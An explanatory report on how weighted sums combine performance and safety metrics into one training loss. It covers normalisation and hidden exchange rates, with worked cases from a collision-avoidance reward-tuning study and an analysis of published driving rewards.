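# Combining performance and safety objectives into one loss: weights, normalisation and hidden trade-offs

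## How a weighted sum makes one loss out of several metrics

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its internal numbers in small steps to lower or raise one figure. The figure is called a *loss* if training lowers it and a *reward* if training raises it, and changing its sign turns one into the other. Training shapes a *policy*, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its next action or answer. For a robot or a simulated aircraft, engineers often write the reward by hand, adding points for arriving and subtracting points for hitting something. For language models, the score more often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers have trained on human or AI judgements to score answers.

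A delivery robot should be quick and avoid running into people, so its developers measure both. Each measure is a *component* of the loss. Training needs a single loss because every step depends on which of two slightly different policies is better. If one policy is faster and the other has fewer collisions, training can't determine which is better until someone decides how to combine the two measures.

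The commonest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

L = w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + … + wₙ·mₙ

Here each m is a component and each w is its *weight*, the number that multiplies it before the components are added. Components where more is better, such as distance covered, enter a loss with a minus sign. A weight's effect on the sum depends on the unit of its component, although people often choose weights as if they were a list of priorities.

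### Weights have units

Suppose m₁ is time in seconds and m₂ is a number of incidents. Seconds and incidents cannot be added directly, so w₁ must be in units of loss per second and w₂ in units of loss per incident. The weights have these units even when both are set to 1.

The units of loss cancel in the ratio w₂/w₁, which leaves seconds per incident. This ratio is the *exchange rate* between the two components, the number of seconds by which time must fall to keep L the same when incidents rise by one. Doubling every weight doubles L for every policy without changing their ranking, so the weights affect the choice between policies only through the exchange rates. A sum of n components has n − 1 independent exchange rates.

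Policy A for the delivery robot averages 300 seconds per delivery and causes 40 minor incidents in a month of trials. Policy B averages 320 seconds and causes 25. With both weights at 1 and time in seconds, A has a loss of 340 and B a loss of 345, so minimising the loss selects A. If someone on the team records time in minutes without changing the weights, A's loss becomes 5 + 40 = 45 and B's becomes 5.3 + 25 = 30.3. Minimising the loss now selects B, although both policies behave as before.

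The usual remedy is *normalisation*, which rescales each component so that it has no unit. One popular form, min-max scaling, maps a chosen lowest value to 0 and a chosen highest value to 1. If the team takes 200 to 400 seconds as the range for time and 0 to 100 as the range for incidents, A scores 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 and B scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85, so B has the lower loss. If a more cautious colleague widens the incident range to 0 to 1,000 to allow for a bad month, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.625, so A has the lower loss again.

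| Treatment of the two components (both weights 1) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Seconds per incident | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 340 | 345 | 1 | A |
| Time in minutes | 45 | 30.3 | 60 | B |
| Min-max, 200–400 s and 0–100 incidents | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2 | B |
| Min-max, 200–400 s and 0–1,000 incidents | 0.54 | 0.625 | 0.2 | A |

The rate in the fourth column determines the result in the last one. B takes 20 seconds longer than A and causes 15 fewer incidents, so the two policies tie at 20/15, or 1.33 seconds per incident. Anyone who would give up more time than that to avoid an incident should choose B, and anyone who would give up less should choose A. Every row sets a rate above or below 1.33, but in no row did anyone consider how much time avoiding an incident is worth. In the last row, each incident counts for a tenth as many seconds because the range was widened,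 even though it was widened out of caution.

### What the normalisation formulas do to the rate

Three formulas cover most practice. In each, m is the raw component and m′ the rescaled one.

- Min-max scaling: m′ = (m − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
- Standardisation: m′ = (m − mean) / standard deviation
- Division by a target: m′ = m / target

In a plain sum, the subtractions in the first two formulas shift every policy's loss by the same amount, so normalisation affects the choice only through its divisors. The exchange rate after normalisation is the ratio of the nominal weights multiplied by the ratio of the divisors. With min-max scaling and equal weights, an incident is worth the width of the time range divided by the width of the incident range, which is how 200/100 gave 2 seconds and 200/1,000 gave 0.2. Standardisation uses the two standard deviations instead of the widths, and scaling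 by targets uses the two targets.

Normalisation stops the choice of units from affecting the loss. If the range for time is 200 to 400 seconds, a colleague who works in minutes will write 3.33 to 6.67 minutes and get the same normalised value. Kundu (2020), in *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy*, gives the standard reason for normalising before weighting, which is that objectives can differ by orders of magnitude, and without normalisation the solution will not be consistent with the weights. The paper balances the reliability of a pharmaceutical plant against its cost, using one min-max formula for objectives to maximise and a mirrored one for objectives to minimise, so that 1 is always the best value. Normalisation does not find the right trade-off rate between objectives, but replaces a rate set by the units with one set by the divisors.

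Dividing a metric by a target only works if the metric has a true zero. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country rankings from many statistics, gives an example of an index that divides each country's temperature and humidity by the leading country's figures and averages the two results. Country A's index rises slightly from 2003 to 2004 if temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. This happens because the two scales put zero in different places, which affects division but not min-max scaling or standardisation. Division is safe for seconds and incident counts, but often not for a reward model's score, because its zero point is commonly an arbitrary result of training.

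The formulas also differ in the range of values a component can take. Standardised values have no upper or lower bound. A count divided by its target cannot fall below 0 but can rise without limit. Min-max values lie between 0 and 1 only while the raw values stay inside the chosen range, so a month with 150 incidents on a scale of 0 to 100 gives 1.5.

Many designers clip such values, setting anything beyond an end of the range to the value at that end. Kundu describes one version, the desirability function, which scores an objective 0 at or beyond its worst acceptable value and 1 at or beyond its best. Clipping keeps one extreme value from dominating the total, but it also removes any penalty for further harm once a policy has passed the worst acceptable value. A robot with 1,000 incidents gets the same safety score as one with 100, so the second robot could add 900 incidents to save a single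 second and still improve its total score. Clipping is more useful at the good end of the range. If deliveries faster than 200 seconds earn nothing extra, going faster than that cannot offset incidents. There is a fair case for clipping performance at its good end and leaving harm unclipped at its bad end, but software that clips both components in the same way will also clip harm at its bad end.

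The OECD handbook mentions a related practice called trimming. Before scaling, the Environmental Sustainability Index moves any value below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to the nearer of the two. This is sensible for national statistics, where an extreme figure may well be a reporting quirk. But in a machine's safety record, the worst few per cent of runs may be the crashes, and trimming could understate how severe they were.

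### Ranges that come from the data

Someone has to choose the lowest and highest values. Kundu's weighted sum uses the best and worst values that any permitted design could reach. It is tempting to take them from the results instead, as the handbook's standard min-max formula does with the countries in the sample. Developers who compare policies often do the same with the policies they have.

With only A and B in the sample, the time range is 300 to 320 seconds and the incident range is 25 to 40. A gets 0 for time and 1 for incidents, B gets 1 and 0, and they tie at 1. Under min-max scaling with equal weights, any two policies will tie if each is better on one component and the ranges are calculated from those two policies alone. Standardisation gives the same tie.

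Adding a third policy, even a poor one, breaks the tie. Suppose policy C takes 600 seconds and causes 30 incidents. The time range is now 300 seconds and the incident range is still 15, so an incident is worth 20 seconds. B wins with a loss of 0.07, against 1 for A. Suppose instead that C takes 310 seconds and causes 100 incidents. The ranges are now 20 seconds and 75 incidents, so an incident is worth 0.27 seconds, and A wins with a loss of 0.2, against 1 for B. C comes last in both cases, but its values determine whether A or B comes first.

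Ranking the policies on each component and adding the ranks does not fix this. The handbook gives an example in which four countries are ranked on seven indicators and get points for each place. Country a leads with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. Removing d and recounting the points reverses the order of the other three, with c on 8, b on 7 and a on 6.

For a statistical office, the main problem is that a new year of data can change the minimum or maximum, in which case the handbook recommends recalculating the old scores too. The problem is harder in training because the policy produces the data. If delivery times across the policies early in training have a standard deviation of 50 seconds and incident counts have one of 5, then standardising both and weighting them equally makes one incident count as much as 10 seconds. Later, the policies have learned to avoid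 most incidents, and the standard deviation of incident counts has shrunk to 0.5 while that of delivery times is still 50 seconds. One incident now counts as much as 100 seconds. If instead the policies all settle on the same speed while their safety still varies, an incident counts for fewer seconds. When language-model training normalises scores within each group of sampled answers, the exchange rate between objectives shifts in the same way from one group to the next.

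The same figures show the difference between a component's weight and its *effective weight*, which is its actual influence after accounting for scale and spread. Without normalisation and with weights of 1, a component that varies by 50 among the candidates will nearly always outweigh one that varies by 5. According to the handbook, if two indicators move together, whatever they both measure gets the sum of their weights. A team that adds "hard braking" to "near misses" in a driving loss may therefore double the weight of following too closely without meaning to. Equal weights don't prevent these problems, because they are as much a choice of rates as any other weights.

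### When a constant rate is justified

A weighted sum uses the same exchange rate between metrics everywhere. If an incident counts as much as 2 seconds for a robot with 25 incidents, it counts the same for a robot with none or with 4,000. The rate also doesn't depend on how slow the robot already is, or on any third component. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them, and these are stricter than the formula's popularity suggests.

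The classic treatment is *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), the manuscript of a book that is still the usual reference on the subject. Panchal's engineering course *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, which draws on the published book, teaches additive independence as one of several conditions that fix the form of the utility function. Utility is a number that represents how much somebody wants an outcome.

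Two lotteries make the condition concrete. In the first, a coin toss gives either a fast robot with no incidents or a slow robot with many. In the second, it gives either a fast robot with many incidents or a slow robot with none. Each speed turns up half the time in both lotteries, and so does each incident level. The only difference is which goes with which. Additive independence holds if the person choosing does not care which lottery they get, for any pair of speeds and any pair of incident levels. The lecture slides *Multiattribute Utility Theory* state the condition in this form and give the utility function that goes with it:

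u(x) = k₁·u₁(x₁) + … + k_N·u_N(x_N)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and the k's add up to 1. A sum needs the indifference because it gives both lotteries the same average loss, whatever the weights. Suppose the two speeds are 300 and 400 seconds, the two incident levels are 0 and 40, and both weights are 1. The first lottery has an average loss of (300 + 440)/2 = 370, and the second has an average loss of (340 + 400)/2 = 370.

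Many sensible people would not be indifferent. Suppose an operator can accept a slow robot or a clumsy one, but would lose the contract over a robot that is both. That operator will prefer the second lottery, and no pair of weights can represent that preference.

A weaker condition, mutual preferential independence, is enough for choices without risk. According to *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015), if the trade-offs among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others, an additive function can reproduce the person's ranking of outcomes. The review chapter *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)* distinguishes strength of preference among sure things from preferences among gambles. The stricter condition seems to be the relevant one for training, because a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, raises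 its average reward over many uncertain runs, which is a lottery.

Additive independence justifies adding the functions uᵢ in the formula, but they may still be nonlinear, so that the fortieth incident counts for more or less than the first. The plain sum w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ also assumes that each uᵢ is linear. A constant exchange rate therefore requires that the components don't interact and that each additional unit of a metric matters as much as the last.

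Sometimes both are nearly true. If every incident is a scratch that costs 30 euros to repair, and the operator pays the driver by the minute, then both components are amounts of money and can be added. The assumption gets worse as the components affect each other more. The handbook quotes a finding that sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plant growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects, so an index that adds the four will be too low when all four are high. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general expressions that contain the additive function as a special case, and also considers their use as approximations where the assumptions fail. The most charitable view of most weighted losses in machine learning is probably that they are approximations too. A linear approximation is reasonably accurate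 near the policies the designer had in mind when choosing the weights, but training can take a policy far from them.

### One component paying for another

In a weighted sum, a big enough advantage on one criterion can offset a disadvantage on another. The handbook calls this *compensability*, and this report also calls it *substitution*. In the handbook's example, two countries are scored on four equally weighted indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both add up to 24, so an additive index ranks them level, although living conditions in the two would be very different. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6.

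A sum with fixed weights puts no limit on how much safety can be traded for performance. If one incident counts the same as 2 seconds, saving 200 seconds offsets 100 extra incidents, and saving 2,000 seconds offsets 1,000 at the same rate. The robot's trade is limited only because delivery time cannot fall below zero. A delivery that takes 300 seconds can get at most 300 seconds faster, which would offset 150 incidents. Many performance measures, such as distance driven, points scored and tasks finished, have no such bound and can grow for as long as the system keeps running. With these measures, enough performance can offset any amount of harm. A crash penalty in a driving reward can be offset in this way, however large the designer makes it.

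According to the handbook, a weight in an additive index is a rate of substitution, even if the person who chose it meant it as a measure of importance. In one method the handbook reviews, experts divide 100 points among the components, but their answers express importance, not rates of substitution. Someone who gives 80 points to safety and 20 to speed has not said how many seconds an incident is worth, because nobody mentioned seconds or ranges. The handbook expresses doubt that questions about importance can reveal what people would actually give up. In conjoint analysis, another method it describes, respondents say which whole scenarios they prefer, and the rates are calculated from their answers. For the robot, they would say whether they prefer A or B.

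If no gain on one component should ever make up for a loss on another, the handbook considers both the sum and the geometric mean unsuitable and instead uses methods that only count how many criteria favour each option. Machine-learning designers more often use thresholds and limits. A second reason to use them is that some balances between performance and safety cannot be reached by any choice of weights.

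### Tuning an aircraft's collision avoidance

*Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) shows most of these techniques in use, including a way to make substitution between metrics progressively harder while still adding them. The team wanted a neural network to do the job of ACAS Xu, a system that tells large uncrewed aircraft how to avoid other traffic. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in precomputed tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. A network could handle both together without the terabytes that a single combined table would need. The team believed an earlier network had performed worse than the tables partly because its reward was badly tuned.

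The study contains two sums, one inside the other. The inner sum is the reward used to train the network. It consists of a few fixed penalties and is not a trained scorer, although Cone and colleagues call it a "reward model". The network lost 1 point if the two aircraft came closer than a set distance (a near mid-air collision). It lost smaller amounts for issuing an alert (telling the aircraft to manoeuvre), for reversing the direction of a manoeuvre, and for ending an alert. Without the last penalty, a network could avoid the reversal penalty by stopping the alert for one step and then starting a new one in the opposite direction.

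The researchers kept the near-collision penalty at −1 and used a search program to look for the best values of the other three penalties, relative to it, between −1 and 0. To judge each setting, they trained a network with it and ran the network through 50,000 simulated encounters. They selected the encounters so that half would end in a near collision if the aircraft did nothing, because only 544 would in an unselected batch of the same size. Then they measured how often near collisions, alerts and reversals occurred.

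The outer sum turned those three rates into one score for the setting. Each rate M was first divided by a target, namely the rate that ACAS Xu itself achieved, and then bent:

R = M / target

S = R²/2 − 1/2

V = w₁·S₁ + w₂·S₂ + w₃·S₃

Lower values of V are better. A metric exactly on target has R = 1 and scores 0. A perfect metric has R = 0 and scores −0.5, the lowest possible score. A metric at twice its target scores 1.5, and one at three times its target scores 4. Beating the target lowers V only a little, while missing it raises V increasingly steeply, so the exchange rate between two metrics now depends on the current values of both.

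The transformed sum lets good results on two metrics offset a poor result on the third, but only up to a limit. With three equal weights, two perfect metrics contribute −0.5 each, so the third can contribute at most +1 if the total is to be no worse than that of ACAS Xu, which is 0 by construction. Solving R²/2 − 1/2 = 1 gives R = √3, or 1.73 times the target. A plain sum of the ratios, without squaring, would have let the third metric reach 3 times its target.

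The ceiling on each metric depends on its weight. If the weights add up to 1, a metric with weight w can reach 1/√w times its target before perfect results on the other metrics can no longer make up for it. Cone and colleagues settled on weights of 0.05 for near collisions, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals, which puts the ceilings at about 4.5, 1.1 and 2.6 times the targets. The safety metric therefore had by far the loosest ceiling. They weighted alerts heavily because many of the trained networks lowered the near-collision rate by alerting in close to 100% of encounters, which no pilot or controller would tolerate. The heavy weight favoured networks that did not do this. The team kept adjusting the weights as it saw which policies scored best, which took little computing because old simulations could be rescored without running them again.

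The nominal weights, 0.05 for near collisions and 0.80 for alerts, understate how heavily the collision-avoidance system's loss penalises near collisions. The target for near collisions, just under 1 in 1,000 encounters, is about 198 times smaller than the target for alerts, just under 1 in 5. Close to the targets, an encounter with a near collision therefore adds about as much to the loss as 12 encounters with an alert, even though its weight is 16 times smaller. At the setting the researchers finally chose, near collisions occurred at 6 times their target rate during tuning. Because of the squaring, each encounter with a near collision then counted as much as about 68 with an alert, and near collisions contributed 0.92 of the total score of 1.49.

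The weights affected which setting scored best. Setting 124 had about a quarter fewer near collisions than setting 46, the eventual choice, but it alerted in 42% of encounters instead of 22%. With the weights the team used, setting 46 scored 1.49 and setting 124 scored 1.90, where lower is better. With three equal weights the order reverses, with setting 46 at roughly 7.2 and setting 124 at 3.8. Training starts from random values, so the team trained three networks for each setting and kept the best. Two of the three from setting 124 alerted practically all the time, so it would have been a bad choice anyway.

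After 147 settings, some of which the researchers picked by hand because the search program kept returning to unstable regions, setting 46 had an alert cost of 0.0007. The untuned reward had used 0.01. Taking a near collision as 1 point in both cases, tuning raised its price from 100 alert costs to about 1,400. The researchers then restored a look-ahead feature that they had switched off to save computing time, and compared the systems:

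| System | Near collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Tuned network | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu (the target) | 0.098% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning cut near collisions by 61% and reversals by 75%, but increased alerts by about 35%. The comparison used the same encounters as the tuning, so the gains on new traffic could be smaller. The tuned network was still worse than the existing ACAS Xu tables on all three metrics, with about 2.4 times as many near collisions but only 11% more alerts. Near collisions were also the metric that the weights allowed to worsen the most.

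## Driving rewards that add crashes to progress

Cone and colleagues could aim for the rates that ACAS Xu had already achieved. Researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning seldom have such a target, but the points they assign to distance and collisions still set an exchange rate between kilometres and crashes, even if nobody calculates it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated it for a set of published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021, revised 2022).

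The team, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, collected 19 papers on learned driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied 10 closely and wrote to their authors, because the papers seldom gave enough detail to recompute a reward. Only one of the 10 fully stated its reward function, its conditions for ending a run, the length of its time step and its discount factor (which sets how much less later rewards count).

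Many driving rewards give points at every time step but subtract a collision penalty only once, so the length of the step changes how much a collision counts. At one point per step, a collision penalty of 10 cancels the reward from one second of driving if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but only a third of a second of driving if it lasts a thirtieth. One paper's first author could not say how much simulated time a step covered.

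### The parked car and the crash

The first check compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the second, so a sound reward should give it the higher total over the whole drive. Knox and colleagues estimated both totals for 9 of the 10 papers, leaving out one whose task made collisions impossible. In 7 of the 9, the total was higher for the crash than for staying parked.

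Five of the nine show how this happens. CARLA (2017), an open driving simulator that many later papers use, was published with a reward. The CIRL system (2018) and a 2019 study of driving through a roundabout used the same simulator. A 2018 study trained a car to cross intersections where it could not see all the traffic, and LeTS-Drive (2019) trained one to drive through crowds.

| Reward | G(crash) | G(idle) | G(success) | Higher: crash or idle? |
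|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Crash |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | Crash |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | Crash |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | Idle |
| LeTS-Drive | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | Idle |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is scored from 0 to 1. A car makes up the maximum damage penalty by moving 0.02 millimetres. In the roundabout study, a collision takes off 10 points, but a car at 5 metres per second gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the loss in about a fifth of a second. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and a car at 60 km/h gains 60 points every tenth of a second.

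Probably none of these designers thought a crash was worth a fifth of a second. A penalty of 100 looks severe beside a speed reward of 60, and the mistake becomes clear only after multiplying the 60 by the hundreds of steps in a trip. In the terms of the previous section, the speed component's effective weight is far larger than its nominal weight suggests.

All seven rewards still give a completed trip a higher total than a crash. A crash ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. In the CARLA reward, that loss is about 500 points at the halfway mark and makes up nearly all of the deterrent. Such a reward can teach a car to avoid crashes, but it gives the car no reason to stay parked when the trip is too dangerous to make. The deterrent also shrinks as the car nears its destination. Ten metres from the end, the car loses only 10 points of progress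 by crashing.

Knox and colleagues had to assume a speed and a route length for several papers. Where a component rewards the car for doing more of something, they generally assumed the best possible value, which raises both G(crash) and G(success). They also left out discounting, which they regard as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. Different assumptions would change the totals, but the margins in the table are wide enough that the order doesn't depend much on them. One of the seven failing rewards came from a racing video game, and the researchers say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

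### From an indifference point to kilometres per collision

A reward can pass the first check and still be very lenient. Most people accept some risk of a crash every time they drive, so the second check measures how much risk a reward allows before staying parked scores better. It uses a standard idea from utility theory. If a crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving, there must be some probability p of arriving at which the gamble is exactly as good as not driving:

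G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

This p is the *indifference point*. Moving the terms around gives the number of completed trips per crash at that point:

p/(1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle))

The numerator is the reward lost by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is the reward gained by completing the trip. To convert the result to distance, Knox and colleagues add one half, for the half of the route covered before the crash, and multiply by the route length.

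With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of 100 per crash and a route of 10 km, a completed trip earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. Driving and parking therefore have the same expected score when the car completes 95/10 = 9.5 trips for every crash. Including the 5 km driven before the crash, that is 95 + 5 = 100 km per collision. Driving scores better than staying parked only if the car averages more than that distance between collisions.

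If the penalty is 3 instead of 100, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points and scores higher than the parked car. There is then no indifference point, because even a car that crashed on every trip would score higher than one that never left.

For a reward this simple, the break-even rate does not depend on route length. With r points per kilometre and a penalty of C points per crash, it is C/r kilometres per collision, which is the exchange rate between the two components. The first check does depend on route length. A penalty of 3 fails it on a 10 km route and passes on a 4 km route, although the exchange rate is 3 km per collision on both. A penalty of 100 passes on a 10 km route and would fail on any route longer than 200 km. The second check is therefore more informative, and the first is best seen as a quick way to catch the worst cases.

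The two rewards that passed the first check did so on very short routes. Knox and colleagues estimated the intersection route at about 20 metres. The reward has an indifference point of 0.835, or about 5 completed crossings per crash, which comes to 0.11 km per collision. For LeTS-Drive they assumed a route of 40 metres and found an indifference point of 0.9617, or about 25 completed trips per crash and 1.02 km per collision. (Their appendix prints G(crash) for LeTS-Drive as −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the published indifference point.)

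Both of these rewards penalise time instead of rewarding distance, so a parked car keeps losing points. LeTS-Drive subtracts 1 point per second. The calculation stops at 120 seconds, but a 39-minute wait would lose the car as many points as hitting a pedestrian at walking pace. In the intersection study, a 202-second wait would lose it as many points as a crash. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same danger for a car stuck behind an obstacle. Once the penalties for waiting add up to more than the collision penalty, driving into the obstacle gives the better total.

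Knox and colleagues then compared the break-even rates with human crash records. They took the rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre for American drivers aged 16 to 17, the group with the most crashes for the distance they drive, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the risk for a legally drunk driver of that age. This gives about 75,000 km per collision for a sober teenager and roughly 2,000 km for a drunk one. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager before staying parked scored better.

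The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor collisions, while a simulator can register every contact, and because a small map full of pedestrians is harder to drive than an average road. Correcting for both differences might narrow the gap considerably, but neither seems likely to account for a factor of 2,000.

### How the weights came about

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or changed the components until they were satisfied with the driving. They could judge the driving by eye, without a written score like the one Cone and colleagues used.

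Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car circling forever to collect progress points, and they suggest that trial and error had probably removed them. A car going in circles is easy to notice, but a few dozen test drives are too few to distinguish a car that crashes every 1,000 km from one that crashes every 75,000 km, so the acceptable crash rate implied by a reward can be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

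Tuning a reward by trial and error has other drawbacks. The designer tunes the weights for one learning algorithm in one setting, usually with shorter training runs than the final one, so they may not suit other algorithms, other settings or longer training. If the designer later compares several algorithms, the one used during tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues see trial and error as a good way to tune temporary hints that are separate from the real reward, and to discover from a car's behaviour that the reward left out something important.

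Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes, or steering straight, as well as outcomes. Researchers call this *reward shaping*, and they use it because a car that is rewarded only on arrival learns slowly. It also adds trade-offs that are harder to defend than those between outcomes. Using a little more fuel to avoid collisions can be a real improvement if the weights are right, but nobody benefits from accepting a collision for better lane-keeping. Yet a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

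### The car that refuses to move

Low crash penalties have a practical defence. A car crashes often at the start of training. If it crashes every 2 km, and the reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 per crash, then driving loses 98 points every 2 km, while parking loses nothing. The algorithm correctly learns to stay parked. It then gets no more driving experience, so it never becomes good enough for driving to score better than parking. A designer who sees this will naturally lower the penalty until the car moves, which may well be why many of the published weights are so low.

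Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but reject low penalties as the solution. A penalty that keeps the car moving has to suit its current skill, which changes during training, while the harm done by a crash stays the same. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. In the example, the penalty could start at 1 point, below the 2 points the car earns between crashes, and reach 100 once the car drives more than 100 km between crashes. The small penalty would only help the car learn early on, and the final policy would be trained on the true reward.

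The argument is sound, but the study did not test it and leaves a demonstration to future work. The last part of the schedule would probably be the hardest. At a penalty that matches a sober teenage driver, the car must average about 75,000 simulated kilometres between crashes, so the algorithm has to learn from an event that almost never happens. A high final penalty therefore takes a lot of computing time, but this does not show that the true exchange rate is lower.

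### Pricing everything in money

A schedule of this kind needs a true value as its target. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every component in money. The reward would be the total change in net profit that a drive causes for everyone it affects, including passengers, other road users and the operator. Because all the components would share a unit, nobody would have to choose weights.

Governments already put a price on deaths, using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay 142 dollars to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, page updated March 2026) gives 14.2 million dollars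 as the current figure, for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Knox and colleagues used the 2020 figure, 11.6 million dollars.

Even a rough calculation with this figure gives a far stricter reward than any of the nine. Suppose that one collision in 200 kills somebody and that a kilometre of travel is worth 1 dollar. Deaths alone then add 71,000 dollars to the average cost of a collision, so the exchange rate is at least 71,000 km per collision. If a kilometre were worth 10 dollars, the rate would still be at least 7,100 km, compared with about 1 km for LeTS-Drive. These inputs are invented, but even a hundredfold error would not close the gap, so using a debatable price to choose the collision penalty is much better than using none.

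Several parts of a driving reward are hard to price. Some penalties for breaking the law are fines, but others are hours in court or time in prison. Passenger comfort is hard even to measure. Progress is also hard to price. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Both cover the same share of their routes on average, but the researchers would much rather commute in the second. A fixed price per kilometre gives both the same value, so a designer would need to price each possible drop-off point, and that price depends on why the passenger is travelling.

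American regulators also still disagree about the monetary value of a life. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at 26 million dollars, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting that the evidence came from only four studies, some of them surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday (Federal Register, 2026). It also cited the outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied a lower value to people over 65. Other agencies use one value for all ages. Anyone who sets a collision penalty for a self-driving car also has to decide whether it should depend on the victim's age, and using a single figure for everyone is one way to decide.

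In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency argued that these values had conveyed more certainty than they deserved, and critics accused it of valuing human life at zero. The agency still counts the emissions that a rule prevents, and officials can consider them without a money value. A weighted sum doesn't allow that kind of judgement, because a harm with no assigned value has a weight of zero.

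Pricing crashes also allows enough extra revenue to offset any amount of harm. At $14.2 million per death, a fleet that earned an extra $15 million by driving more aggressively, and killed one more person as a result, would have the higher total. The value of a statistical life describes what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, so it does not by itself justify imposing a risk on a pedestrian who gains nothing from the trip.

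Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that used money as its training objective, and the idea does not seem to have spread. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that driving rewards consistently ignored economic factors such as fuel. The closest example may be a decision framework by Mokhtari and Wagner that includes the value of a lost life. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) mention this framework in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*.

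### Driving rewards since the study

Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add their reward components without explicit weights. The reviewers object that this puts safety on the same level as progress. Judging by the calculations above, however, a collision penalty of 10 points is itself a weight, and in most of these rewards it puts safety far below progress. The simplest rewards also give the same penalty for a scrape at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. LeTS-Drive is an exception, because its penalty grows with the square of the speed.

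*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists reward components ranging from progress towards a goal to smooth steering. One is a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which the car would also receive while parked. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) sums four components: distance along the lane, speed, a penalty for straying from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty that depends on how the drive ends. Designers still set some values by trial and error. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), where passengers can tell the car to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop, they chose rewards and penalties of 2, 10 and 50 points "after empirical fine-tuning". The 50-point penalty applies when a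 passenger calls for an emergency stop and the car keeps its speed or accelerates.

A newer approach does not fix one set of weights before training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) follows an earlier system, Gigaflow, in drawing most of the weights at random and giving them to the network as inputs. The weight for keeping to the centre of the road, for example, can be anything from 0.000025 to 0.0025. This is meant to fill the simulation with many kinds of driver, but one network also learns to drive under many different exchange rates. Knox and colleagues discuss combining the reward components only after training, so that an operator could adjust to a change in fuel prices without retraining. Someone still has to choose the weights for the car that goes on the road, and the two checks apply to that choice too.

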